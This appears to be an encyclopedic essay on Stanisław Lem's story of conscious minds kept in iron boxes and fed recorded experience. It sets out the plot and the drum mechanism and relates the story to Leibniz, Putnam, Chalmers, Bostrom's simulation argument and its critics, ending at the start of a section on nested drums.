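# Professor Corcoran's boxes: Stanisław Lem's story of conscious machines in an artificial world

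## The story and how the boxes work

"Professor Corcoran's Boxes" is the usual name for a short story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006). In it, a scientist keeps conscious electronic minds in iron boxes and feeds them an artificial world from a slowly turning drum. That world consists of recorded tape, and in it the minds fall in love, do physics and lose their faith. They have never experienced anything else, and all but one of them take it for the only world there is. The story takes up fourteen pages in the Polish edition of 1971, and most of it is one man explaining his machine to another.

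The listener and narrator is Ijon Tichy, a space traveller about whom Lem wrote from the early 1950s until 1999. *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary* (Jarzębski, 1977) places Tichy in the line of Baron Münchhausen and Gulliver, and finds that his adventures often return to the motif of a false world, usually one that language, ideology or a narrow theory has falsified. In Corcoran's laboratory, wiring creates the false world. The story was first printed in the 1961 collection *Księga robotów* ("The Book of Robots"), according to BookBrainz's *I (Profesor Corcoran)*. It had no title there, only the numeral I. It opened a set called "Ze wspomnień Ijona Tichego" ("From the Reminiscences of Ijon Tichy"), which has five numbered pieces according to *Ze wspomnień Ijona Tichego, pt. 4* (Main). Polish publishers have printed the set together with Tichy's voyages, the *Star Diaries*, since 1966,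 although *Nie być Indiotą. O „Dziennikach gwiazdowych” Stanisława Lema* (Wołk, 2017) notes that the 1976 edition left it out. *Metafizyka światów fantomatycznych Stanisława Lema* (Lipski, 2025) points out that the title mentioning the boxes is unofficial in Polish too. The story appeared in English in *Memoirs of a Space Traveler*, translated by Joel Stern and Maria Swiecicka-Ziemianek, which SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* dates to 1982.

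### A visit at night

One evening Tichy's friends press him for a story. He is tired of the stars and talks instead about the inventors and neglected scientists who turn up at his door, most of them cranks with a perpetual-motion machine. Corcoran was different. Tichy had met him nine or ten years earlier at a scientific conference. After they had talked for a few minutes, Corcoran suddenly asked what Tichy thought about ghosts. Tichy said he had no settled opinion. Corcoran told him he was a man without prejudices, handed him a card and warned him to telephone before he came.

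That same evening Tichy dines with Savinelli, a lawyer specialising in cosmic law, who gossips freely over his second bottle of Sicilian wine. He remembers Corcoran as a half-mad cyberneticist. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, and Lem's generation used the term when discussing thinking machines. Corcoran was promising when he was young, but he told people to their faces what he thought of them until he had mortally offended all his teachers and colleagues. Then he inherited a large sum, bought an old building outside the city and turned it into a laboratory, with robots as his only assistants. No journal will publish his work, but he doesn't mind.

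Tichy asks Savinelli whether Corcoran believes in ghosts. Savinelli nearly chokes on his wine and answers that Corcoran doesn't even believe in people. He means this literally, since he says Corcoran is a solipsist, someone who holds that only his own mind exists, or at least that he can know of no other. To Corcoran, everyone else is a figure in a dream, so he can be as rude to them as he likes. Tichy replies that such a man could very well believe in ghosts.

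Tichy telephones the next day, and a robot answers. Corcoran rings back a day later, at eleven at night, and says that Tichy can come at once. The laboratory, which Tichy has always taken for a disused factory, is dark. Corcoran, a gaunt man in glasses and a grey coat covered in acid burns, leads him through one steel door after another, up a spiral staircase and across a huge hall where rain comes in through missing panes, to the last door, the only one with oiled hinges.

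The boxes stand behind it on shelves in two rows, except for one that sits by itself higher up. Tichy remembers counting twelve or fourteen. They look like pirates' treasure chests, cast iron with domed lids, and each carries a paper slip in a cellophane sleeve. When Corcoran tells him to listen, Tichy hears a hum fainter than the buzz of a dying fly.

The conversation that follows is mostly a lecture, much of it shouted. Corcoran explains the boxes and the drum and introduces some of the inhabitants. When Tichy asks how the boxes can fail to notice that they are boxes, Corcoran calls him an ass and asks whether he notices his own atoms. Earlier visitors, whom Corcoran considers idiots, all began by protesting at his cruelty. Tichy instead observes that the professor supplies only raw material, the impulses, much as the world does for a human being. Tichy's thoughts and feelings when he looks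 up at the stars belong to him, not to the world, and he reasons that the same must be true of the boxes. The tone changes only at this point, when Corcoran agrees drily and suddenly looks smaller.

Corcoran then explains why he built the boxes. Since childhood he has doubted that the world is real, and he lists the oddities that feed the doubt, from mislaid objects and déjà vu to the ghosts he asked about at the start. He points to the box on the high shelf, the madman, who has concluded from similar oddities that he is an iron box in a dusty laboratory. Tichy then infers, as Corcoran has been waiting for him to, that their laboratory may itself be inside somebody else's. Corcoran replies that they have nothing left to discuss, thanks him for coming and says goodbye.

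Tichy ends by telling his friends that he does not know whether the boxes still run. He imagines that Corcoran climbs the staircase every night, stands in the dark listening to the hum, and is tempted to reach in and rescue someone, but never does.

### From the drum to the box

Corcoran's explanation starts from the human senses. A person knows he has a body, or is holding a book, because his sense organs send stimuli along the nerves to his brain. If an experimenter excites the olfactory nerve exactly as a carnation would, the person smells a carnation even when none is there. If the experimenter does the same with every nerve, the person perceives whatever the experimenter chooses to send.

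The machine applies this to brains that have never had any other input. Corcoran says each box holds an electronic system that produces consciousness on the same principle as a human brain, but out of different materials. He offers no test of this. Tichy believes him because he sees no reason not to, and the rest of the story depends on Corcoran being right. Each box has receptors that do the work of eyes, ears, nose and skin. Their leads run to the drum rather than out into the room. The drum stands on edge in a corner like a millstone and turns so slowly that Tichy has overlooked it.

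The drum contains tapes, which hold the electrical stimuli that match everything a person might run into in an eventful life. Corcoran's catalogue of them, which Lipski quotes from the Polish edition, begins with "hot southern nights and the murmur of waves" and goes on through funerals, drinking bouts, the taste of apples and pears, snowstorms and family evenings by the fire to the screaming on the decks of a sinking ship. Anyone who lifted the lid would see only shiny tape with marks on it. Corcoran describes the marks as white zigzags at one point and punched holes at another, and elsewhere he speaks of film, but the inconsistency doesn't seem to matter to the story.

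So what is it like to be one of these boxes? Corcoran describes five of them:

- A red-haired, green-eyed girl of seventeen, a statesman's daughter with the figure of a Venus. She is in love with a young man who passes under her window almost every day and who will be the ruin of her.
- A scientist on the point of completing a general theory of gravitation for his world, the world whose outer limit is the steel wall of the drum. He expects to have to fight for the theory alone, and he is going blind.
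- A member of a college of priests, living through the worst days of his life because he no longer believes that he has an immortal soul.
- A woman of extraordinary beauty. Corcoran knows what she sees when she stands naked before the mirror, which jewels she likes and what tricks she uses on men. She wears orchids in her hair and has a scar on one shoulder blade from a stiletto.
- The madman on the high shelf, whose belief will soon land him in an asylum.

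Corcoran breaks off before he gets to the others. The scar shows what it means to have a body in this world. In the laboratory, the woman's body is a cluster of marks on tape, but to her it has weight, smell and a history. She can't find the marks by examining her shoulder, just as Tichy can't find his atoms by examining his.

The people a box meets are also recorded on the drum. Tichy has some trouble with this, so Corcoran compares it to a dream, though he calls the comparison inexact. A dreamer talks to strangers without knowing that his own brain has made them up. The people a box talks to don't exist outside the apparatus either, but the box hasn't made them up. Its family, its lovers and the thousands of strangers in its streets are recordings that reach it from outside its own brain, as other people reach us.

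### Why it is not a gramophone record

A *New York Times* review, reproduced in Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, describes the drum as a store of all the experiences a person may have in a lifetime. Something must also determine which recording a box receives next. Corcoran is most emphatic that a box's life is not laid down in advance like the melody on a gramophone record, which he is sure is how Tichy pictures it. Lipski uses the gramophone comparison only to describe how the pickups slide over the tapes, and it suits that purpose.

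Unlike a record, which has a single groove, the drum has many series of tapes running in parallel, and at any moment a box could be reading from any of several. It reads them through a pickup made up of hundreds of microscopic collectors, since sight, smell, touch and the sense of balance each have a separate channel. The box's brain combines the channels into one coherent scene. A selector determines which tapes the pickup reads, and it works at random as long as the box is passive. When the box acts, its own impulse moves the pickup to a different tape.

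While Corcoran is talking, the sun is rising in the scientist's world, and the scientist is walking in the garden around his laboratory, as he does every morning. The pickup is on a tape that holds the garden's light, cool air and perhaps gravel. Now he suddenly wants to talk to somebody. That wish is an electrical event in his brain, and it travels down the leads and moves the pickup to another tape, where the collectors start to gather whatever is there. The scientist experiences leaving the garden and finding someone to talk to. If Tichy had the lid off, he would see a small mechanical part move sideways. If the scientist had strolled on without this wish, chance would have picked the next stretch of tape, and a visitor might have turned up or it might have started to rain.

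Corcoran dismisses the rest as technical detail, but some of it affects whether the machine could work. If every answer in a conversation is a recording, the drum must hold a suitable reply to whatever the scientist says, and the pickup must jump to it. If the scientist could make any of three remarks at each of ten turns, there would be 3^10, or 59,049, possible conversations. Many of them could share recordings, but the drum would still need an enormous stock to cover a conversation over breakfast. The machine would also need to keep track of what has happened. Corcoran says that the boxes can embrace people and kill them, so if the scientist kills a man, the machine must not later play that man's greetings. Lem provides no mechanism for this. His description is enough to make the point about the groove, but nobody could build the machine from it.

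The point about the groove is correct but incomplete. A box's life depends on what the tapes contain, what is selected at random while the box is idle, and what the box itself does. If the same box ran twice from the same start, it would very likely live two different lives, whereas a record plays the same thing each time.

On this basis Corcoran says that his creatures have free will, by which he means something fairly modest. Chance adds nothing to their freedom, since it operates only when they are not acting. He says that the same things limit their will as limit ours, namely character, passions, inherited defects, outward circumstances and intelligence, and he does not claim that their impulses come from nowhere. A box is free in the sense that its next experience can depend on what it wants, and nobody has written down beforehand what it will want. Philosophers would call this a compatibilist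 notion of freedom, one that a person can have even if his wants have causes. People who think that human beings have some further kind of freedom will not find it in the boxes, but Corcoran would presumably challenge them to find it in human beings.

Corcoran tells Tichy flatly that the young man will be the girl's ruin and that the scientist will lose his sight, but he doesn't explain how he can know this if no one has fixed their lives in advance. The blindness is easier to explain. It could be part of the scientist's body, like a hereditary disease, so that every tape he might move to has failing eyes on it. The girl's love affair is harder to explain, since it seems to depend on the sort of choice that the selector is there to leave open. Lem allows for two explanations. Corcoran may know her character well enough to predict what she will do, or the drum may have less variety than he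 likes to think, so that several of her tapes lead to the same outcome.

### Leibniz's monads and Savinelli's solipsist

Before explaining any of this, Corcoran gives Tichy a riddle. He calls the boxes the most perfect electronic brains in the world and says they are perfect because they are good for nothing. He describes them as Leibniz's monads, which he has given physical form.

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that reality ultimately consists of monads, which are mind-like substances without parts. He said monads have no windows, meaning that nothing enters or leaves them, and each one's perceptions unfold entirely from within. They seem to act on one another only because God created them so that their inner histories would agree. The idea's appeal to Corcoran is easy to see, because his boxes are also closed to the outside. Other computers take in data about the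 world and give back something useful, but his boxes do neither. They sit on a shelf, and everything that happens to them happens inside the apparatus.

Corcoran's boxes are not exactly like Leibniz's monads. A monad produces its own perceptions, while a box receives them by wire from a drum across the room, so the windowless thing is the box and drum together. Leibniz's monads also all mirror the same universe, each from its own point of view, whereas the boxes may not share a world. Corcoran sometimes speaks of "their" world and sometimes of the scientist's or the madman's, and he never describes two boxes meeting.

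Savinelli's dinner-table gossip about a solipsist fits Corcoran poorly. Corcoran insists that a dozen minds on a shelf love and suffer as he does, so he plainly believes in minds other than his own. The doubt he confesses to Tichy is about whether the world is real. The boxes' situation comes closer to what Savinelli described. The girl of seventeen would be wrong to think that hers is the only mind there is, since the priest and the scientist are a few feet away, but she would be right to think that the young man under her window has no mind.

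## Could a mind in a box find out, and are its beliefs false?

Corcoran claims that his boxes cannot discover what they are and that their hands, gardens and lovers are an illusion. One claim could be true without the other. A box might never learn about the drum and still be right that it has hands, just as people were right about water long before anyone knew its chemistry. The usual definition of a sceptical hypothesis combines the two claims. Lipski, following the Australian philosopher David Chalmers, defines it as a scenario that nobody can rule out and that, if true, makes most beliefs drawn from experience false.

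### Atoms and boxes

In his retort about the atoms, Corcoran argues that nothing can feel what it is made of. A box does not feel its iron, just as Tichy does not feel his carbon. Tichy replies that he does know about his atoms, from physics. This is a good reply, because Corcoran has shown only that a box cannot feel that it is a box, and people have worked out many things that nobody can feel.

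But physicists could infer that there are atoms from effects that people can observe, such as the way atoms jostle specks of dust in water and combine in fixed proportions. A box could infer the drum in the same way only if something in its experience pointed to a drum. As long as the machine runs properly, the box experiences only gardens and snowstorms. The scientist might well discover atoms, if the tapes hold the right readings, but they would be the atoms of his own world, and he would learn nothing from them about Corcoran's laboratory. Corcoran is certain that this man, in the words that Lipski quotes, "will never even guess that his world is not real", but another box, the madman, has guessed.

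### The madman's evidence

The madman relies on the moments when the machine seems to run badly. He has a mechanical explanation for several things that other people would put down to chance, nerves or the supernatural:

- Telepathy is a short circuit, which would let impulses meant for one mind leak into another.
- Foresight is a jump to a later tape.
- Déjà vu is a jammed selector, so that the same stretch plays again.
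- A run of odd events, of the kind people remark on when three happen in a week, is the selector swinging.

He is right about what he is, but is he entitled to believe it? That depends on how much more likely his experiences are in a boxed world than in an ordinary one. Bayes's rule gives the relation:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if boxed ÷ probability of the evidence if not boxed)

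In an ordinary world, people have déjà vu and mislay their keys, and they remember a dream about an accident only when one follows. If nine people in ten could make a list like the madman's by the age of forty, the fraction in brackets could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, however faulty the machine is, because no probability exceeds 1. Odds of one in a million would rise to at most 1.11 in a million. Even if only one person in a hundred could make such a list, the odds would rise to at most one in ten thousand. The boxes' brains work on the same principle as ours, so they presumably misremember as we do, and the madman would have had some of his déjà vu even if the selector worked perfectly.

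Written predictions would give him better evidence. If he wrote down five events in advance, each with a one in a hundred chance, the probability of all five happening in an ordinary world would be one in ten billion. He would still need a reason to attribute this to a jumping pickup rather than genuine clairvoyance. A single machine would explain all four oddities, which is some reason to prefer it, but a weaker one than it seems because he devised the machine to explain them.

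His belief also goes well beyond his evidence. Nothing in his experience indicates whether the box is iron or the laboratory dusty, so he is right about those details by luck, which most philosophers would not call knowledge. If a jammed selector caused his déjà vu, his belief has some connection to the fact, but he can't tell those episodes from the ones his own brain produced.

The Polish philosopher Filip Kobiela is more hopeful that the madman could find out. In a 2021 essay, "Mózgi elektronowe w skrzyni" ("Electronic Brains in a Box"), he calls the minds "corcoranoids" and considers whether they could recognise the simulation. A review of the volume containing it, *Filozoficzny Lem. Wybór tekstów Stanisława Lema i opracowania* (2022), describes two arguments that they could. The argument "from anomalies" is the madman's, and it relies on glitches in the world. The other is that progress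 in simulation techniques gives people who know how to build such worlds grounds to suspect that they live in one. This argument applies better to Corcoran, who builds such worlds, than to the madman.

Corcoran also has a list of oddities, and they raise his odds by the same small factor. The factor is no larger because the madman is right, which shows only that a belief of this kind can be true, and that was never in dispute. But Corcoran could experiment on his machine to find out how strong the evidence is, at least for machines like it, though Lem doesn't have him try. He could record every jam of the selector and whether a box then reports déjà vu, and count the reports that come when nothing has jammed.

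### Tests for a false world

Lem took up the problem again in *Summa technologiae* (1964), a non-fiction book about future technology. In it he coined the word "phantomatics" for a technology that gives people artificial experiences and responds to what they do. According to *What Did Lem Think Over?* (Dzida, Jędrejek and Łukasik, 2022), Lem held that once phantomatics exists, nobody can be certain whether they are in the real world or an artificial one. They can only judge which is more probable.

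*Filozoficzny Lem. Wybór tekstów Stanisława Lema i opracowania* summarises a discussion by Paweł Grabarczyk, another contributor to the 2021 volume, of tests that a user of such a machine might try. The user could try to catch the moment when the simulation starts or stops, look for an object found in only one of the two worlds, or notice that his body isn't reacting as it should. These tests are for people who came in from outside. A box has never entered its world, knows no other to compare it with, and has no second body that could differ from the one on the tapes. Grabarczyk also points out that human designers, unlike an all-knowing demon, would have to foresee everything the user might do. This point does apply to the boxes, because the drum's stock is finite and an ingenious box could try to ask for something that isn't on it.

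In *Solaris*, a novel Lem also published in 1961, the psychologist Kris Kelvin devises a test that a box might adapt. He has just arrived at a research station above an alien planet, and what he has seen there makes him fear that he is delirious. He asks a satellite for the galactic meridians it crosses at 22-second intervals, to five decimal places. He puts the printed answer in a drawer without reading it, then works out the figures himself, and the two sets agree. He reasons that his own brain could not secretly have done the months of calculation needed to invent the satellite's answer, so the station's computer must exist and he must be sane.

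Schwitzgebel and Moore, in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, ran similar tests before they came across Kelvin's, which they acknowledge in a note. They argue against a strict form of solipsism, which leaves no room even for an unconscious part of one's own mind. Eric Schwitzgebel took about two seconds each to guess which of twenty four-digit numbers were prime, and he got eleven right. When he checked a spreadsheet's answers by hand, his results matched nineteen of them, and the one mismatch was due to a slip in his own long division. In a memory test, he recalled seven of twenty three-digit numbers, but the list that Alan Moore showed him afterwards followed the decimal expansion of 1/2012, as Moore said it would. Schwitzgebel then lost seventeen of twenty games of speed chess to Moore. It is hard to see how a universe consisting only of Schwitzgebel's consciousness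 could contain something better than he is at primes, memory and chess. Schwitzgebel and Moore accept that it could be an evil demon or a computer.

Suppose the girl of seventeen lost at chess in the same way. She would be right to conclude that something exists besides her own mind, because the drum does. But she could not tell from losing that it was a drum, since a real opponent would have beaten her too.

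The scientist might learn more if the drum failed the test. Schwitzgebel used numbers between 1000 and 4000, excluding multiples of 2, 3 and 5. That leaves 800 numbers, and a tape could easily hold the answers for all of them. But if the scientist asked a calculating machine in his world to multiply two ten-digit numbers, there would be more than 10^19 possible pairs. No drum in the corner of a room could hold all the answers, and Corcoran mentions no part that multiplies. If every calculating machine and every clerk did well on familiar calculations and badly on new ones, the scientist would have a far more telling anomaly than déjà vu.

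A box would have to reverse Kelvin's procedure, though. Kelvin hides the printed strip because he distrusts his own brain, whereas a box should distrust the strip, since everything it sees on paper comes from the drum and its own impulses move the pickup. If it did the multiplication first, it might steer the pickup to a strip showing the answer it expected. It should read and memorise the machine's answer before doing the multiplication in its head, because the drum supplies sensations but not thoughts.

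We cannot say whether this would expose Corcoran's drum. The scientist has nearly finished a general theory of gravitation, so the drum must have given him consistent measurements for years, which the machine Corcoran describes could not easily do.

### The demon, the vat and the word "iron"

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes imagined a powerful demon deceiving him with experiences of earth, sky and his own body, none of which exists. If the demon makes a man believe he is walking in the mountains, his belief is false. Corcoran thinks of his boxes in the same way, and most commentators on the story have agreed with him.

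The American philosopher Hilary Putnam replaced the demon with a computer and the deceived man with a brain in a vat. He published his argument in 1981, twenty years after Lem's story, though the similarity doesn't show that he had read it. Putnam concluded that a brain that had always been in a vat could not correctly think that it was in one, because words get their meaning partly from what their users have been in contact with. Our word "tree" refers to trees because people have dealt with trees. The brain has dealt only with states of a computer, so its word "vat" refers to whatever in the computer gives it experiences of vats. The brain isn't in one of those, so when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is false.

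This is a problem for the madman's belief that he is an iron box. He learned the word "iron" from the tapes, and if it refers to the iron in his world, he isn't made of it. On Putnam's theory his belief is therefore false, and the doctors at the asylum are right to that extent.

The madman's word "iron" might still refer to real iron if the recordings were made from it. The recordings would connect his word to the metal, much as our word "Napoleon" refers to a man none of us has met. Putnam rules this out in his own example by supposing that the machinery came about by chance, but Lem never says where Corcoran's recordings come from. The madman could also fall back on a vaguer belief, that something that isn't part of his world causes everything he perceives. He doesn't need to have handled real iron to think that. This vaguer belief is true, and it is the only part of his original belief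 that the oddities could support.

### Chalmers and the boxes

Chalmers starts from a similar view of meaning and uses it to defend ordinary beliefs. In "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2003), he considers someone who has lived in a computer simulation since birth and who says he is reaching for a glass of water. By "hand", "glass" and "water" this person means the digital things he has always dealt with, and he really is reaching for a digital glass with a digital hand. He may be wrong about what these things are ultimately made of, but his statement is still true, just as someone who is wrong about the chemistry of a drink can still be right that he drank it.

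For Chalmers, then, the idea that one lives in a simulation is a claim about what the world is made of, and it leaves the world in existence. He breaks it into three claims and adds a fourth, that the underlying computation was designed to simulate a world. Lipski checks them against the boxes and against the personoids of "Non serviam", a piece from 1971 in which Lem reviews an invented book about conscious beings inside a computer:

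| Claim | Corcoran's boxes | Personoids |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the world's space and time created it | Yes | Yes |
| Computation underlies its physical processes | Unclear | Yes |
| The mind is outside that space but interacts with it | Probably | Probably, on indirect evidence |
| The maker meant it to simulate the real world | Yes | No |

Lipski concludes that Corcoran is wrong. He thinks the boxes are mistaken about the fundamental nature of their world but right about most everyday matters, and that their southern nights are real. He doesn't think the doubtful entry in the table affects this conclusion. If the impulses on the tapes don't encode a computation, he suggests, electrical processes underlie the boxes' world directly. This "electrical hypothesis" would undermine their everyday beliefs no more than the computational one would.

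Lipski also finds Lem inconsistent. The narrator of "Non serviam" insists that what the personoids perceive really exists, inside the computer and independently of them, while Corcoran calls the boxes' world unreal. Lipski considers two differences that might justify this. A box and its drum are separate devices, while a single computer holds both the personoids and their world. The boxes' world also resembles ours, while the personoids' world is mathematical. He concludes, reasonably, that neither difference makes one world real and the other illusory. Lem also wavers in *Summa technologiae*, where he calls the phantomatic world fictional but opens the chapter by saying that he doesn't know whether its experiences are only illusions.

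Part of the conflict may come from mistaking Corcoran's opinions for Lem's, which Kobiela is careful not to do. But the machines also differ, because the personoids' computer calculates a world while the drum stores sensations. This difference matters more than the two Lipski considers.

### Is there a garden on the drum?

In his later paper "The Virtual and the Real" (2017), Chalmers argues, according to Lipski, that virtual objects are real because they have causal powers. A virtual stone in a computer game can break a virtual mirror, whereas a mirror in a novel breaks only because the author wants it to.

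Suppose the scientist throws a stone at a mirror. His impulse moves the pickup to a tape on which a mirror shatters. The tapes are real and cause his experiences, but the marks for the stone do nothing to the marks for the mirror, just as a picture of a stone in a film doesn't break a picture of a mirror. The argument from causal powers therefore doesn't cover the stone and the mirror.

The electrical hypothesis doesn't solve this problem. Electrical processes, like those in a computer, could make up a garden only if some part of the machine kept track of where each tree stands and what has happened to it, and updated that record when the scientist cut off a branch. Corcoran describes only a store of how gardens look, sound and smell. Nothing happens in the garden when the scientist goes indoors, so if he believes that it rained on his roses while he slept, he is wrong.

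Lem's machine may contain more than Corcoran mentions. If it never plays a man's greetings after he has been murdered, something in it probably keeps a record of who is dead, and Chalmers's defence begins to apply to whatever that record covers. The same record would help the drum pass the scientist's tests. A drum without such a record would leave the boxes with more false beliefs and a better chance of finding out. This isn't always so, because a large enough stock of recordings could, without calculating anything, pass every test a box had time to run in its life.

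Even on a bare drum, some of the boxes' beliefs would still be true. The priest has lost his faith. Apples do taste sweet to the boxes, and a stone will look as if it falls when a box lets go of it. The scientist's theory of gravitation may even be true of Corcoran's world, if somebody recorded the tapes there. His belief that he has hands has a better claim to be true than his belief that he has a garden, because his hands are with him on almost every tape and usually move when he wants them to. He has hands if he means only something that stays with him and moves in this way.

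The boxes' beliefs about other people are the hardest to defend as true. The inhabitants of Chalmers's simulation can be right about one another's feelings, because many of them are real people connected to the same computer. Lipski leaves contact between minds out of his analysis. The girl of seventeen might be right that the young man under her window loves her if he were another box on the shelf. But he is a recording, so he has no mind under any theory of what her words refer to.

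## Do the boxes show that Corcoran may be in a box himself?

The girl of seventeen cannot tell that the young man under her window is a recording, and Corcoran suspects that he is equally unable to tell whether his own world is real. Near the end of Tichy's visit, he gets Tichy to voice this suspicion. The madman believes that somebody made him, and Corcoran asks what this maker, the madman's God, thinks. Tichy replies that this God thinks he is just like the madman. The owner of the dusty laboratory where "we" stand on the shelves could then also be a box, built by a scientist "más genial todavía" (more brilliant still), in the words of the Spanish translation, *Diarios de las estrellas* (Lem, 1979). Tichy continues the series to infinity, with each experimenter a god to his own Adams and Eves and the creation of another god above him.

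### From one shelf to an endless chain

Neither man sets out the reasoning in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. A mind can get all its experience from a machine and be unable to tell.
2. Corcoran has built such minds, so they exist.
3. Corcoran and Tichy have had no experience that such a mind could not have.
4. So Corcoran and Tichy may be on somebody's shelf.
5. The owner of that shelf is in the same position, and so is his maker, without end.

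A person can conclude that he may be in a box without building one. Descartes reached a similar doubt just by imagining a deceiving demon. Why, then, did Corcoran build his boxes?

Kochanowski (2020), in *Koncepcja „boga ułomnego” i jej warianty w wybranych utworach Stanisława Lema*, a study of the flawed gods in Lem's fiction, argues that Corcoran can't verify his suspicion that he is in a box himself, and can only run an experiment showing that such a belief might be true even if it is mad. Kochanowski disagrees with the critic Małgorzata Szpakowska, who thinks that Corcoran takes a perverse satisfaction in having fooled his creatures. The story supports Kochanowski on the motive, since Corcoran says yes when Tichy suggests that he built the boxes because of this suspicion, though Corcoran could have had both motives.

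If the boxes are conscious, the experiment shows that a mind can live on recorded stimuli without immediately noticing that they are recorded. Before Corcoran built the boxes, a critic could have denied either point. The experiment also gives Corcoran conscious boxes to count.

Jarzębski (1986), in *Stanislaw Lem's Star Diaries*, finds in the story the idea that human beings can reach self-knowledge only by repeating the act of creation. They have to construct a reality in their own image that is wholly separate from the one they live in. He thinks this idea appears in its purest form in Corcoran's laboratory.

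This is a persuasive account of what drives Corcoran, but it is less clear what he learns about himself. A medical student learns about her own heart by dissecting somebody else's because she already has good reason to think that hearts are alike. Corcoran has no such reason to think that his world is like the one on the drum. He wanted to find out whether it was, and he created the likeness he sees. He learns what his condition would look like from outside if he were in a box.

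The step to an infinite series of makers is also weaker than it sounds, because it rests only on the claim that each maker may have another above him. That makes a chain of any given length possible, but it doesn't make a long one likely. If every maker had an even chance of having a maker above him, the chance of ten makers in a row would be 1 in 1,024, and the chance of an endless series would be zero.

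### Bostrom's three propositions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an argument in 2003 that could supply the probability Corcoran lacks. Bostrom, in *The Simulation Argument*, a web page that collects the debate, summarises it as the claim that at least one of these propositions is true:

- Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have vastly more computing power than now.
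- Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own past, which Bostrom calls ancestor simulations.
- We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The argument rests on a piece of arithmetic:

f_sim = (f_P × N × H) ÷ (f_P × N × H + H) = (f_P × N) ÷ (f_P × N + 1)

Here f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations, and f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman. N is the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. H cancels out because Bostrom assumes a simulated history contains as many people as a real one.

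If only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and those that do run a thousand simulations each on average, then f_P × N is 10 and f_sim is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent. The fraction f_sim can be small only if f_P × N is small, so the alternatives to living in a simulation are that almost no civilisations become posthuman or that those that do run hardly any simulations.

Bostrom still has to get from a fraction of people to what any one of them should believe. He uses a rule that he calls a bland principle of indifference:

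Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Cr stands for credence, or degree of belief, and SIM is the hypothesis that one lives in a simulation. If 91 per cent of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no other information about which group you are in, you should be 91 per cent confident that you are simulated. People reason this way about their blood group before having it tested. Bostrom thinks we have no grounds at present for ruling out any of the three propositions, so he doesn't conclude that we live in a simulation.

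### Fourteen boxes and three billion people

When Lem published the story in 1961, the world had some three billion people. Corcoran has fourteen boxes at most. If nobody else has built any, the fraction of minds in boxes is

14 ÷ (3,000,000,000 + 14), or about 1 in 214 million.

Under Bostrom's rule, that would also be Corcoran's credence that he is in a box. To raise it to one half, he would need three billion boxes. So his experiment supports the claim that his being in a box is "possible" and, taken by itself, also that it is "very improbable". Bostrom concludes "almost certainly" only if simulated minds greatly outnumber the rest.

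Corcoran might reply that his boxes are only the first of many. If he expects later engineers to build billions of them, he has good reason to worry that he is in a box himself. But that reason comes from his forecast about engineers, which he could have made without building anything. His own circumstances don't suggest mass production, since no journal will print his work and the boxes have no practical use.

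### Weatherson's objections

There is something odd about this calculation, since Corcoran can walk over to the shelf and see that he isn't one of the fourteen. The philosopher Brian Weatherson bases an objection to Bostrom on a similar point. In *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (Weatherson, 2004), a blog post restating his published reply, he grants for the sake of argument that simulated people outnumber the rest, but he denies that this determines how confident we should be that we are simulated.

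Weatherson knows that he isn't feeling cold, so the number of people who do feel cold has no bearing on whether he is one of them. He thinks only beings whose experiences he couldn't tell from his own could matter to the calculation. Experiences vary so much that he may well be the only member of that group. In that case, if he is made of flesh, so is everyone in the group, and the huge number of simulated people outside it is irrelevant.

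The box most like Corcoran is the scientist, who also has a laboratory and glasses and expects to fight for his work alone. But the scientist is going blind and works on gravitation, and Corcoran knows that neither is true of him. By Weatherson's standard, none of the fourteen boxes gives Corcoran reason to suspect that he is in one. Bostrom replies that Weatherson has misinterpreted the principle of indifference and hasn't addressed the arguments for it.

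Some philosophers think that the argument still works if it is about how likely various worlds are before one looks at the details. Corcoran would then consider all the worlds built on the same plan as his, with one maker, fourteen boxes and three billion other people. In some of them, a gaunt professor who seems to have chewed one side of his moustache is the maker. In others, the same professor is in a box and a different man looks at the shelf. Corcoran can't tell from his own appearance which kind of world he is in. This version avoids Weatherson's objection, but it requires deciding which worlds count as built on the same plan, and how much weight to give a far-fetched world that contains an astronomical number of boxes. For Corcoran, the chance that he is in a box is much the same as before, about 1 in 214 million.

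Weatherson's other objection is that he can simply see that he is a material being. He accepts that a simulated person would think the same, but denies that this settles what he himself can tell. Someone who has drunk four martinis may not notice that he can't manage steep steps safely, but it doesn't follow that he couldn't tell he was safe after two. Similarly, a simulated person's failure to notice that he is simulated doesn't show that a material person can't tell that he is material.

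Weatherson openly assumes that he is material. He thinks he may do so because he is only trying to block an argument that starts from our ordinary beliefs about the world, not to convert a sceptic. That seems fair against Bostrom, but it is little help to Corcoran, who has doubted those beliefs since childhood. The scientist in the box could also give the speech about martinis with complete confidence.

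### A bug in the formula

The simulation argument's arithmetic also has a problem, which comes from cancelling H, the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) point out in *A patch for the simulation argument* that most people could be unsimulated even if most civilisations became posthuman and ran ancestor simulations.

Bostrom's formula can greatly overstate the share of people who are simulated, as an example with ten civilisations shows. Nine become posthuman after a billion people have lived in each, and each of the nine then runs a hundred simulations of its past, making 900 billion simulated people. The tenth never becomes posthuman but lasts long enough for ten trillion people to live in it. The formula gives 90 ÷ 91, or about 99 per cent simulated, while the true figure is about 8 per cent.

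Bostrom and Kulczycki suggest two ways to fix the argument. The first is to assume that the period before the posthuman stage doesn't differ by a vast factor from one civilisation to another, which excludes the tenth civilisation. The second is to use what people know about their place in history. A person who knows that he is among the first billion in his civilisation can ignore nearly everyone in the tenth. He is then one of 900 billion simulated people or one of ten billion unsimulated ones, so the fraction who are simulated is again 90 ÷ 91.

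Neither repair helps Corcoran. His difficulty is the number of boxes, and no assumption about the length of history turns fourteen into three billion.

### Can there be a drum inside a drum?

Lem's machine creates a further problem for the endless chain. Nobody in the story raises this problem, which is an inference from Corcoran's account of the drum.

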